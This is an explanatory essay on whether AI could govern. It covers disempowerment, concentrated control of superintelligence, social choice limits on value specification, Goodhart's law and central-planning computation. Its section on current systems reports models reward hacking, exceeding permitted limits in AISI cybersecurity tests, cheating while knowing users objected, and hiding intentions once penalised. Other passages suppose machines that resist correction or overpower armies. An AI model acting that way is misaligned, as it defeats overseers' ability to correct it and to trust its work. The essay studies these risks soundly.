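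Citizens could lose power without a coup and without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, people lose leverage that they seldom think of as political. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, and strikes and mass resignations have little effect when few people work. Each company or ministry adopts AI because its rivals do, and those that benefit can then lobby against rules that would slow adoption. Elections might continue, but officials would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

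Oil provides a partial test, since it gives rulers an income that does not depend on most citizens' work. In a study of 113 countries, Michael Ross (2001) found that states rich in oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and did not find that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them more autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. A country evidently does not have to become autocratic when its government depends less on citizens for money. But oil states still need soldiers, clerks and police, so the comparison covers only part of what AI might change.

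A ruler with a capable machine would still depend on other people, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and chips, and for some time they will need technicians. Selectorate theory suggests that such a ruler could be fragile at first. If he needed the support of 10 engineers, and only 50 people in the country could do their work, a defector would have a one in five chance of a place under the next ruler, so keeping the engineers loyal would take large rewards. That weakness would last until machines could maintain themselves, after which neither the machine nor its owner would need much of a coalition.

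On this argument, machine rule would differ from autocracy in substance, and would be worse. Stalin needed railwaymen, informers and tax collectors, any of whom might stall. An algorithmic ruler that had replaced them would be less constrained than any autocrat in history.

### The dispute over concentrated control

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speculated about an economy in which AI systems "give out resources" to people according to what the systems "think makes sense to reward in humans". The computer scientist Boaz Barak replies in *All Watched Over* (2026) that this treats AI as a parent and people as its children, an arrangement much like rule by a benevolent dictator. He expects AI to become far more intelligent than humans but denies that people must therefore give it authority. He argues that no one should have a monopoly on intelligence,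 whether a government, a company or the AI itself, and that a model's good character cannot replace democratic procedure. He adds that although not all US presidents have been saints or geniuses, the country has lasted 250 years because of checks and balances.

Barak admits that Amodei was uncertain. Amodei also wrote of AI systems in the plural, and many systems competing to allocate resources are not obviously a dictator. A more serious problem for Barak is that, by his own account, intelligence grows with computing power and the largest systems will be in ever larger data centres. Citizens with small models may then be a weak check on whoever owns the large ones. American courts have no army, and presidents obey them partly because officials and soldiers might not follow a president who did not. If machines replaced those officials and soldiers, a constitution would need another way to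 enforce court rulings. Barak argues that engineers and legislators must build the distribution of power into AI from the start, but he does not say how.

More pessimistic writers argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. If a government research agency built the first one and the director refused to hand it over, the president could send the army to the data centre, but the machine could defeat the army. The legislature could pass a law, but the director could ignore it. Democracy would continue only if the director allowed it, and it would make little difference whether the agency belonged to a democracy or a dictatorship.

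This argument has two possible exceptions. Progress might be slow enough, and access wide enough, that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous generation combined. Or developers might train the machine to protect democracy and to refuse anyone who told it to stop. In the second case, nobody could correct a mistake in the developers' definition of democracy or adopt a better form of government that people thought of later.

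The best reply is that "by default" assumes the system has a large lead over its rivals. A system that was only slightly better, in a building that needs outside power and supplies, could not hold off an army and every competing system at once. There may also be options between an obedient machine and an uncorrectable one. Developers could try to build a machine that refuses to help anyone seize power but accepts changes approved through a public procedure involving several independent bodies. Nobody has shown that this would work in a system more intelligent than its overseers, so these points make the pessimistic conclusion less certain but do not refute it.

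*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a forum post, takes the unusual view that one person, or a small group, in control of an obedient superintelligence may be the least bad option. Its author believes that power has corrupted rulers because they had to fight for it and feared losing it. A ruler whose position was perfectly secure would have no reason to be cruel, and could make his subjects "wealthier than kings" while giving up almost nothing himself. He would also get honest advice. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, a party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed. A truthful machine would have exposed the scheme. The author expects that most such rulers would become better people over decades or centuries.

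The post also argues against distributing powerful AI widely. A rifle gives each owner a small, fixed amount of force, whereas a powerful AI can improve itself and invent weapons. If millions of people had one, the post argues, preventing catastrophe would take surveillance so thorough that it would concentrate power again. Barak's essay does not answer this in detail.

The author puts the chance of a good outcome under a single ruler at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10%, but admits that these are guesses based on indirect evidence. Even if the figures are right, the bad outcome might never end, since a ruler with such a machine need not die of old age or fear a rebellion. The ruler would also have to win a competition for power before the security of holding it could improve him, and the author concedes that such competition favours bad people and makes them worse.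 The author acknowledges that rulers have historically treated their subjects according to how much they needed their loyalty, and that without this need, how people live depends entirely on what the ruler happens to want.

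## Can what a society wants be written down as an objective?

An AI system needs an objective, whereas a human ruler can govern with vague or contradictory aims. Value specification is the task of turning what people want into an objective. Inoue treats an AI whose objective agrees with human values as a philosopher king, but human values conflict. Whoever specifies the objective therefore has to decide whose values count and how to combine them. Even then, the system may optimize the objective as written rather than what people meant by it.

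### Whose values count?

AI developers already face a small version of this problem when they train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers have found these people through online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Freelancers found this way may be good enough judges of whether an answer is polite, but taking the job gives them no claim to decide how a country taxes inheritances.

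A state could ask its registered voters instead. That would leave out children, resident foreigners and people not yet born, although decisions about pensions or nuclear waste affect all of them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people could speak for those who cannot easily state their preferences, such as small children and animals. If asking everybody is impractical, a state could survey a representative sample, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. With any of these methods, the state would still have to decide whose preferences count. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, so an objective based on the votes of the Swiss electorate in 1970 would have recorded only what men wanted.

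### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose a state can afford only one of hospitals, schools or a tax cut. Its citizens fall into three groups.

| Share of citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Hospitals | Schools | Tax cut |
| 33% | Schools | Tax cut | Hospitals |
| 32% | Tax cut | Hospitals | Schools |

A majority prefers hospitals to schools, by 67% to 33%, and schools to the tax cut, by 68% to 32%. But a majority also prefers the tax cut to hospitals, by 65% to 35%, so the majority has no consistent ranking even though every citizen does. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

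A parliament can escape the cycle by holding two votes in a row, but the order of the votes then decides the result. If members first choose between hospitals and schools, hospitals win that vote and then lose to the tax cut. If they start with schools against the tax cut, hospitals win in the end, and if they start with hospitals against the tax cut, schools do. A machine instructed to do what the majority wants would have the same problem. Whichever option it chose, about two-thirds of the citizens would have preferred one particular alternative.

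In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for society, and he asked for four things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- Society's ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so that if hospitals rank above schools and schools above the tax cut, hospitals also rank above the tax cut.
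- If everybody prefers one option to another, society's ranking does the same.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. A dictator in his sense is someone whose preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else wants. That person need not hold any office.

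Arrow's theorem is a mathematical result, so no amount of computing power can get round it. It shows that any voting rule without a dictator must give up at least one of the other conditions, not that democracy is impossible or that every voting system has a secret dictator. Majority voting gives up consistency, as the example shows. But majorities do not cycle if people's views lie along a single scale, say from low taxes to high, and everybody likes a tax rate less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem covers only rankings, so it does not apply to a rule that takes account of how strongly people feel. A machine might estimate strength of feeling from people's behaviour better than a ballot paper can measure it. It would still need some way to compare one person's loss with another's, and people who knew that strong feelings counted would have a reason to exaggerate.

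According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual way to avoid dictators and vetoes is to weaken the independence condition. The Borda count does this by giving each option points for its place on each ballot. Suppose three citizens prefer a new road to a canal and two prefer the canal, so the road wins. A planner then adds a slightly more expensive but otherwise identical canal, which everyone ranks just below the original. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, the road gets 6 points and the original canal gets 7. The original canal now wins, although nobody has changed how they rank it against the road.

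AI developers may be using this voting system without having chosen it. In ordinary RLHF, a program gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other. In the usual formula, an answer that is one point ahead should win about 73% of the time. When people disagree about values, the scores combine their conflicting preferences into a single ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, the best-fitting scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It also means that near-copies of one answer can change the result, as the second canal did. Some developers clean their data by first replacing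 each split verdict with the majority's choice, which changes the voting system to the Copeland rule, where answers are ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose such rules deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. That would at least let other people criticise the choice, but it would not make the choice neutral, because whoever picks the voting method can determine the winner. In one of their examples, with 23 voters and three options, three well-known methods each put a different option first.

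### Who sets the weights?

People who share the same goals can still disagree about how much each one matters. Suppose an algorithmic ruler has to choose between a budget that favours roads and one that favours clinics. It predicts each budget's effects on growth, health and equality, and scores each effect from 0 to 10.

| Budget | Growth | Health | Equality | Total if growth counts for 60% and the others 20% each | Total if all three count equally |
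|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Clinics | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Both sets of weights are defensible. In a poor country, faster growth now could pay for many more clinics later, but people who are ill or hungry now may not live to benefit. The two budgets tie when growth gets about 43% of the weight and health and equality split the rest equally. Even a machine that predicted the effects of both budgets perfectly could not determine which side of 43% was right, because the disagreement is about who should benefit and who should wait.

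The scores also depend on political choices. If officials measured health by waiting times instead of life expectancy, for example, the clinics budget might score 4 for health instead of 7, and the roads budget would then win even with equal weights.

Governments already write down some weights of this kind. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, gives officials a formula that counts a pound as worth more to a poorer person. Under that formula, a pound for someone on half the average income counts about two and a half times as much as a pound for someone on the average income. Defenders of machine rule can fairly say that published weights are easier to challenge than a finance minister's unstated preferences. But a minister presents a new budget every year, whereas an algorithmic ruler's weights might settle thousands of decisions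 for decades, so setting them would be one of the state's most political acts. If developers had trained the system on examples, there might be no list of weights to publish.

### Principles that people can share

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Such principles might come from beliefs that many cultures already share (such as support for human rights), from asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or from a democratic procedure. People who dislike a principle may still accept it if the procedure for choosing it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

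This makes it much easier to specify values, since people need to agree only on some principles. But they also disagree about which procedures are fair, and general principles conflict when applied. Most people might accept that the state should protect health and respect personal freedom, and still argue about compulsory vaccination.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find shared principles for a chatbot. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region, and asked them what rules an AI should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

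The researchers then used voting patterns to sort the participants into two groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, so a statement needed support in both to score well. They set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list of principles. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off.

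About half the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's. The public's list placed more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics.

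The experiment showed that public input can go into a model's training without making the model less capable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. They also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. A more serious problem for governing this way is that they left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted, as Sætra's machine would have to. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone else. Requiring support in both groups gives some protection, but not to people in the minority in both. The participants also agreed about most things, but they might have agreed less if the researchers had asked about taxes.

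Developers have since used public input sparingly. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from this experiment, on disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked roughly 1,000 people worldwide to judge how its models should behave, and had changed some of its rules as a result. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts. In all three cases the company decided what to adopt.

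In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a company that writes such a document alone is asking the public to trust it with political choices. He proposes that citizens draft a constitution for AI through hearings and assemblies, and that the law require developers to train their most advanced models on it. He admits that published principles would still not explain how a model reached a particular decision.

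### Goodhart's law

A society that had agreed on its goals and their weights would still need to measure progress towards them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments rely on them to control the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" more generally to mean that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure.

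Suppose a ruler wants to improve health and measures progress by counting operations. A hospital has 100 days of surgery to allocate. A hip replacement takes one day and gives a patient the equivalent of one extra year of healthy life. A heart operation takes four days and gives eight years. The surgeons, who choose patients by need, do 40 hip replacements and 15 heart operations. That makes 55 operations and 160 healthy years.

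While the surgeons choose which operations to do, the number of operations is a good guide to how much patients benefit, because a hospital with 10% more surgery days does about 10% more operations and adds about 10% more healthy years. When the ruler starts to maximise the number of operations, it cancels the heart operations and schedules 100 hip replacements. The hospital now does 82% more operations, but patients gain only 100 healthy years, over a third fewer than before.

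The ruler's designers could tell it to count healthy years instead. Its score would then depend on doctors' estimates of those years, and it might do best by favouring hospitals that estimate generously. Each correction fixes one flaw in the objective, but a more capable machine can find flaws its designers never thought of. Human officials also chase targets, but usually less thoroughly, and some refuse to cancel the heart operations even when doing so would help them meet the target.

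Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and many targets do more good than harm. A hospital that wastes half its surgery days would probably help its patients by aiming for more operations. The danger grows as the ruler pursues a target harder and takes less else into account.

### What current systems do

AI developers call this problem reward hacking. A system scores highly without doing what its designers intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a program that researchers trained to recognise pneumonia from chest scans. It learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on scans from other hospitals. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but much of the evidence he collects comes from developers and independent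 testers.

Some cases are harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins. While training a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about such creatures, and the unwanted habit spread through later models. Several generations of models passed before OpenAI looked for the cause.

In other cases, models break explicit rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks and limited what they were allowed to do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes went beyond the limit to reach the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that one of them, GPT-5.4, cheated at a rate of 14.1%. When researchers asked about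 it afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the longest task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR trusts neither figure. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way, though it warns that the wording of the tasks can affect the rate.

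Misunderstanding does not explain all of this. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models cheated even though they could tell that users would not want them to, and said when asked that they would not do it. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model had to choose between what people had asked for and what the grading program would reward. The longer the model was trained, the more it favoured what the grading program would reward.

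Reward hacking varies widely between models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by Kunvar Thaman, the rate ranged from 13.9% for one model to zero for two others, so reward hacking is not inevitable on every kind of task. Harder tasks seem to make it more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested a range of models on difficult programming problems, but could not include OpenAI's. Nearly all the models tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

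Testing may also miss the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models played simple games in which they could see one score, while a hidden score measured what the researchers wanted. The models did well on the visible score but badly on the hidden one, and further training did not correct this. In one game, a model appeared to behave safely only because it had misunderstood the game. A computer being considered for government could pass its tests by accident in the same way.

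These systems were not governing, and nobody can estimate from programming tests how often a machine would distort a budget. But a computer can check within seconds whether a program runs, while a school reform may take 20 years to show its effects, so a machine that pursues its score would have more opportunity to do so in government. Developers have found partial remedies. According to Rogero, tests with fewer loopholes reduce cheating, but punishing models for the intentions they reveal in their written reasoning can teach them to hide those intentions and cheat anyway.

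### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of Conitzer's co-authors, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that it is a mistake to give a machine any fixed objective. The machine he proposes would aim to satisfy human preferences, but it would start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Its uncertainty would give it a reason to let people stop it.

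Suppose an algorithmic ruler is deciding whether to close small rural hospitals. It estimates a 60% chance that closing them would make people better off by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would make them worse off by 10. If it closes them, the expected gain is 2. If it proposes the closures and lets people veto them, and they judge correctly, the gain is 10 in the good case and zero in the bad one. The expected gain is then 6, so the ruler does better to ask.

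This result depends on people judging well. If they make the wrong decision 40% of the time, the expected gain from asking falls to 2, the same as from going ahead. A machine that estimated a higher error rate would have no reason to consult its citizens, which is roughly the epistocrat's case against voters. The benefit of asking also shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and a machine certain that the closures were good would expect a veto only to do harm. Russell's design is therefore safest while the machine still has a lot to learn, and only if it estimates its own uncertainty correctly.

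Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what people want, since a smoker who buys cigarettes may badly want to give up. And a country has no single set of preferences for the machine to learn. Even with complete data on what every citizen wanted, majority preferences could form a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the machine would still have to weigh growth against health.

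Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes an AI sovereign that would act on people's idealised wishes instead of their present ones. To identify those wishes, the AI would try to correct for people's mistakes, and would also assume that they thought faster and had grown up closer together. It would then act where the resulting wishes agreed. One attraction of this approach is that it would not make today's prejudices permanent.

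Nobody knows how to carry out this calculation. Its result might depend on which facts the imaginary people learned first, or on whose minds the programmers included, and the improved wishes might conflict with one another. Citizens who objected to a decision would find it hard to challenge, because the machine would be acting for wiser versions of themselves that only it could consult. Yudkowsky himself later wrote that nobody should attempt this with the first advanced AI they build.

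### When people change their minds

In 1958 the polling company Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021 the figure was 94%. A machine that had accurately learned American preferences in 1958 and never updated them would still discourage such marriages.

A constitution also lets past generations bind later ones, but most constitutions include a way to change them. Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another in 1933. Each amendment needed the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but people outside the government could still campaign for it successfully. Judges can also reinterpret the existing text.

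Dictators sometimes change course quickly. In March 1921, after peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin replaced the seizure of peasants' grain with a tax and let them sell what was left. His subjects could not vote for this, and they could not have stopped Stalin from reversing it some years later. Still, a machine with a permanently fixed objective would be less flexible than Lenin. It could change policies that failed by its own measure, but it would treat a revolt against that measure as an obstacle, not as a reason to change it.

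Designers could let the objective change, but somebody would have to decide when society's values had changed enough to require a new one. Whoever decided that would hold much of the power that the machine appeared to have. If the machine itself decided, it would probably judge any new objective by the old one and find it worse.

A machine that kept learning from people, as Russell proposes, would not need a formal amendment. But it might influence the preferences it was learning. If its objective were to satisfy people, it could build more clinics, or persuade them over several years to expect less from clinics. Persuasion might well be cheaper, and officials who looked only at satisfaction surveys would not know which it had done.

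## Could a powerful enough computer calculate a plan for a whole economy?

Suppose a country has settled on an objective, and its algorithmic ruler has accurate data on every mine, factory and warehouse. The ruler still has to work out how much steel each factory should get and what the factory should make from it. In a market economy nobody does this for the whole country, because each firm compares prices and decides for itself. Economists have argued since 1919 about whether a central planner could manage without those prices, and much of the debate has been about the amount of calculation required.

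### From Neurath to Lange

In 1919 the Austrian economist and philosopher Otto Neurath proposed running a peacetime economy without money. Governments had allocated coal, grain and steel directly during the First World War, and Neurath wanted a central office to keep doing this. It would draw up several plans in physical terms, such as numbers of houses, tons of coal and hours of work, and people would choose between whole plans. He denied that a single unit could measure everything at stake. For example, whether to save coal or spare the miners depended on how soon engineers could make better use of water power or the sun's heat, which was a matter of judgement.

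Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, replied in 1920. Cottrell and Cockshott set out his reasoning in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), although they reject his conclusion. A farmer living alone can choose between grazing more cattle and hunting more, because he can see what he puts into each and what he gets out. Somebody planning a railway cannot, because the steel, timber and engineers could all go to thousands of other uses. The planner needs a common unit to compare them. Market prices provide one, because firms bid against each other for the same steel. But if the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells capital goods such as steel and machines, so they have no prices. Mises also rejected hours of labour as the unit, because they leave out scarce natural resources and treat different kinds of work as equal. He concluded that socialist planners would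 be "groping in the dark".

The Italian economist Enrico Barone showed in 1908 that a planning ministry could in principle find the right quantities by solving a system of equations, but he doubted that anyone could do it in practice. In the 1930s Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins raised the same doubt, and Hayek added that no central office could collect the necessary knowledge.

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way for planners to set prices without solving the equations. Households would still choose their jobs and buy what they liked, but the state would own the factories, and a planning board would announce prices for capital goods. The board would tell managers to use the cheapest method at those prices and to expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. Suppose that at a price of 100 managers ordered 12 million tonnes of steel, but the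 mills could supply only 10 million. The board would raise the price, perhaps to 120, and if orders then fell to 9 million, it would try a price between the two. It would find the right price by trial and error, much as Lange thought a market did.

Many economists thought this fully answered Mises. Others, including Don Lavoie, later objected that Lange's board would find the right prices only in an unchanging economy, whereas Mises was concerned with one in which technology and tastes kept changing.

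By 1967 Lange thought the trial and error was out of date too. In a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine*, he wrote "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer" and predicted a solution in less than a second. He now saw the market as a calculating device from before electronics. He offered no estimate to support the figure, and he admitted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer.

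### A plan for two goods

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had by then found a way to calculate such plans. In 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines, he developed the method now called linear programming. In a simple example, a country makes only ploughs and stoves, from steel and labour, and its ruler has decided how much each product is worth.

| | Steel (bars) | Labour (days) | Value |
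|---|---|---|---|
| One plough | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| One stove | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Available | 100 | 180 | |

The planner has to choose the numbers of ploughs, *p*, and stoves, *s*, that make 5*p* + 6*s* as large as possible. The plan cannot use more steel or labour than there is, so *p* + 2*s* must be at most 100 for steel, and 3*p* + 2*s* must be at most 180 for labour.

If the country makes only ploughs, it runs out of labour after making 60, worth 300, and leaves 40 bars of steel unused. If it makes only stoves, it runs out of steel after making 50, also worth 300, and leaves 80 days of labour unused. A plan that uses up both inputs has to satisfy *p* + 2*s* = 100 for steel and 3*p* + 2*s* = 180 for labour. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2*p* = 80, so the country makes 40 ploughs and 30 stoves, worth 380.

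The solution also gives prices for steel and labour, although nobody has traded either. With four more bars of steel, the best plan would be 38 ploughs and 33 stoves, worth 388. Four bars add 8, so each is worth 2. With four more days of labour, the best plan would be 42 ploughs and 29 stoves, worth 384, so a day is worth 1. Economists call these shadow prices. The prices also prove that the plan is the best possible. At these prices a plough uses inputs worth 5 and a stove uses inputs worth 6, exactly what the products are worth, and all the steel and labour together are worth 380, so no plan could produce more than that.

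Shadow prices let a planner make comparisons that Mises thought only a market made possible. Suppose an engineer designs a stove that takes four bars of steel but only one day's labour. At shadow prices, its inputs are worth 9 and the stove is worth only 6, so the planner rejects it. A railway planner could compare a bridge and a tunnel in the same way.

But the prices depend on what the ruler wants. If the ruler decides that a plough is worth 8 instead of 5, the best plan is still 40 ploughs and 30 stoves, but the price of steel falls from 2 to 0.5 and the price of labour rises from 1 to 2.5. The new stove's inputs would then cost 4.5, and the planner should adopt the design, even though the amount of steel and the skill of the workers have not changed. Whoever sets the values of finished goods therefore influences which methods count as efficient in every workshop.

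### How the work grows

A person can solve this example on paper, but a real economy has millions of products. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), estimates how long it would take to compute a complete plan. For the best general methods of linear programming, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. Doubling the number of variables raises that limit about 11 times, and multiplying it by a thousand raises the limit about 30 billion times.

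In 2012 a good program on a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. That is enough for one variable for each of the roughly 12 million distinct products the Soviet economy made in 1983, but a useful plan must also account for location, because a winter coat in Smolensk is of no use to somebody in Moscow. With only 1,000 locations, the plan has 12 billion variables and takes about 30 billion seconds, or roughly 1,000 years. Settling for a slightly worse plan saves very little time. Calculating only the right prices and leaving the rest to managers wouldn't help either, because as far as anyone knows, that is just as hard.

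Cottrell and Cockshott had reached a much more encouraging figure in 1993. They assumed that planners had already decided how much of each finished good the country should have, and asked what else it would need to produce. Suppose people need 1,000 tonnes of coal for heating, mining a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel takes 2 tonnes of coal. The 1,000 tonnes of coal require 100 tonnes of steel, which require 200 more tonnes of coal, which require 20 more tonnes of steel. Each round adds a fifth as much as the last, and the totals soon settle at 1,250 tonnes of coal and 125 tonnes of steel.

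For 10 million products, a supercomputer of the mid-1980s would have taken about 1.5 million years to find an exact solution by the standard method, and about three years to run twenty rounds of approximation. Most of the table is blank, since most products are not ingredients of most others, and skipping the blanks saves more time. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* gives the example that nobody puts yogurt into steel. If the average product had 100 direct inputs and the program skipped everything else, the calculation would have taken 17 minutes. When Shalizi's essay appeared, Cockshott replied that critics of planning assumed "pathologically inefficient" methods.

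Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, answered that Cockshott had solved a different and much easier problem. In the plough and stove example, Cockshott's method would confirm that 40 ploughs and 30 stoves take 100 bars of steel and 180 days of labour. It would not determine whether those were the best numbers to make or which stove design to use. Shalizi was right about this. In *How Feasible are Jack Ma's Proposals for Computerized Planning?* (Cockshott, 2019), Cockshott himself reported that a standard linear programming package became too slow for very detailed plans, and offered his own faster method.

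### The same sums on today's computers

Recent proposals for "cybersocialism", as *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) calls it, rely on the growth of computing power since these estimates. A commenter on *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* pointed out that Shalizi had assumed that the planner would use a desktop computer, and that a supercomputer might finish in about a week. The fastest supercomputer of 2023 performed a quintillion (a million million million) operations a second, about ten million times as many as the desktop in that comment. El Capitan, which led the public ranking at the end of 2025, was less than twice as fast as the 2023 machine.

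Supercomputers often reach only about 1% of their rated speed on tables that are mostly blank, because their processors spend so much time exchanging data. The times below assume that a machine rated at a quintillion operations per second runs at 1% of that speed.

| Calculation | Original estimate | Recent supercomputer at 1% of its rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best plan for 12 million products in 1,000 places (Shalizi) | 1,000 years | 3 to 4 days |
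| Choose the best plan for 12 million products in 1 million places (Shalizi) | 30 trillion years | 300 million years |
| Add up the inputs for a chosen plan with 10 million products (Cottrell and Cockshott) | 17 minutes | A tiny fraction of a second |

These estimates of the time needed to choose a plan are rough. If Shalizi's "one second" was three minutes, the 3 to 4 days become nearly two years. He also doubts that thousands of processors could easily share the work, since every industry competes for the same labour. But his formula gives an upper limit on the number of steps, and many problems take far fewer. In 2025 researchers from Google and several universities reported that PDLP, an approximate method, had solved eight of 11 very large linear programmes within six days each on a single computer. The largest of the 11 had 6.3 billion non-blank entries, and a plan with 12 billion variables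 and 100 inputs for each would have about 200 times as many.

A planner can also divide the problem. The economist John Quiggin, in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Red Plenty Coda* (2012), suggested planning for 1,000 industries first and then for 1,000 products within each. By Shalizi's formula, that cuts the computation for a million products by a factor of about 30 million. Quiggin expected the result to be close to the best plan. But it would miss some links between products in different industries, and the more of these links a planner ignores, the more its separate calculations resemble independent firms that fail to coordinate.

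The estimates vary even more for a planner who also decides what each person consumes. Lucas Engelhardt calculated in 2013 that the world's 500 fastest computers together would need about 10 quintillion years to distribute 80,000 goods among 6 billion people so as to satisfy them most. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, found a method that would take about five minutes on one fast machine. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, replied that Cottrell had treated every good separately, although a baseball bat is worth more to somebody who has a ball. If every good can affect the value of every other, each person's satisfaction takes about 60,000 times as many operations to calculate, and the calculation would take about seven months on the same machine, or five hours on the top machine of 2023. Cwik and Engelhardt still conclude that computers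 are too slow, because they think the real problem is much larger and that electricity would limit the calculation. But few pairs of goods interact as bats and balls do, and Cottrell says that no serious socialist wants planners to decide what everyone consumes.

Fixed costs are a harder problem. Linear programming assumes that a planner can make a little more or a little less of anything, but half a railway bridge is useless. If the state must decide whether to build each of 50 projects, there are more than a quadrillion possible combinations. Good programs can rule out most of them without checking each one, but no known method does so quickly in every case. Markets have no general solution either, as Shalizi points out, since industries with high fixed costs tend towards monopoly, so a planner that fell short of the best possible plan could still do better than the market it replaced.

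### OGAS and Cybersyn

Soviet planners worked with far less detail than these calculations require. According to Cottrell and Cockshott, the first Soviet input-output model, in 1960, covered 157 products. In the mid-1980s Gosplan, the state planning committee, still balanced supply and demand for only about 2,000 goods in its annual plans.

In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network that became known as OGAS. A centre in Moscow would exchange data with about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. Glushkov warned that without automation, planning would soon need the labour of the entire adult population.

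The computers of the time could not have handled a complete plan. The BESM-6, a leading Soviet machine of the late 1960s, performed about a million operations a second. At that speed, Cottrell and Cockshott's shortest method would take two or three days, but it needs about a billion numbers, and the machine's main memory held at most about 130,000.

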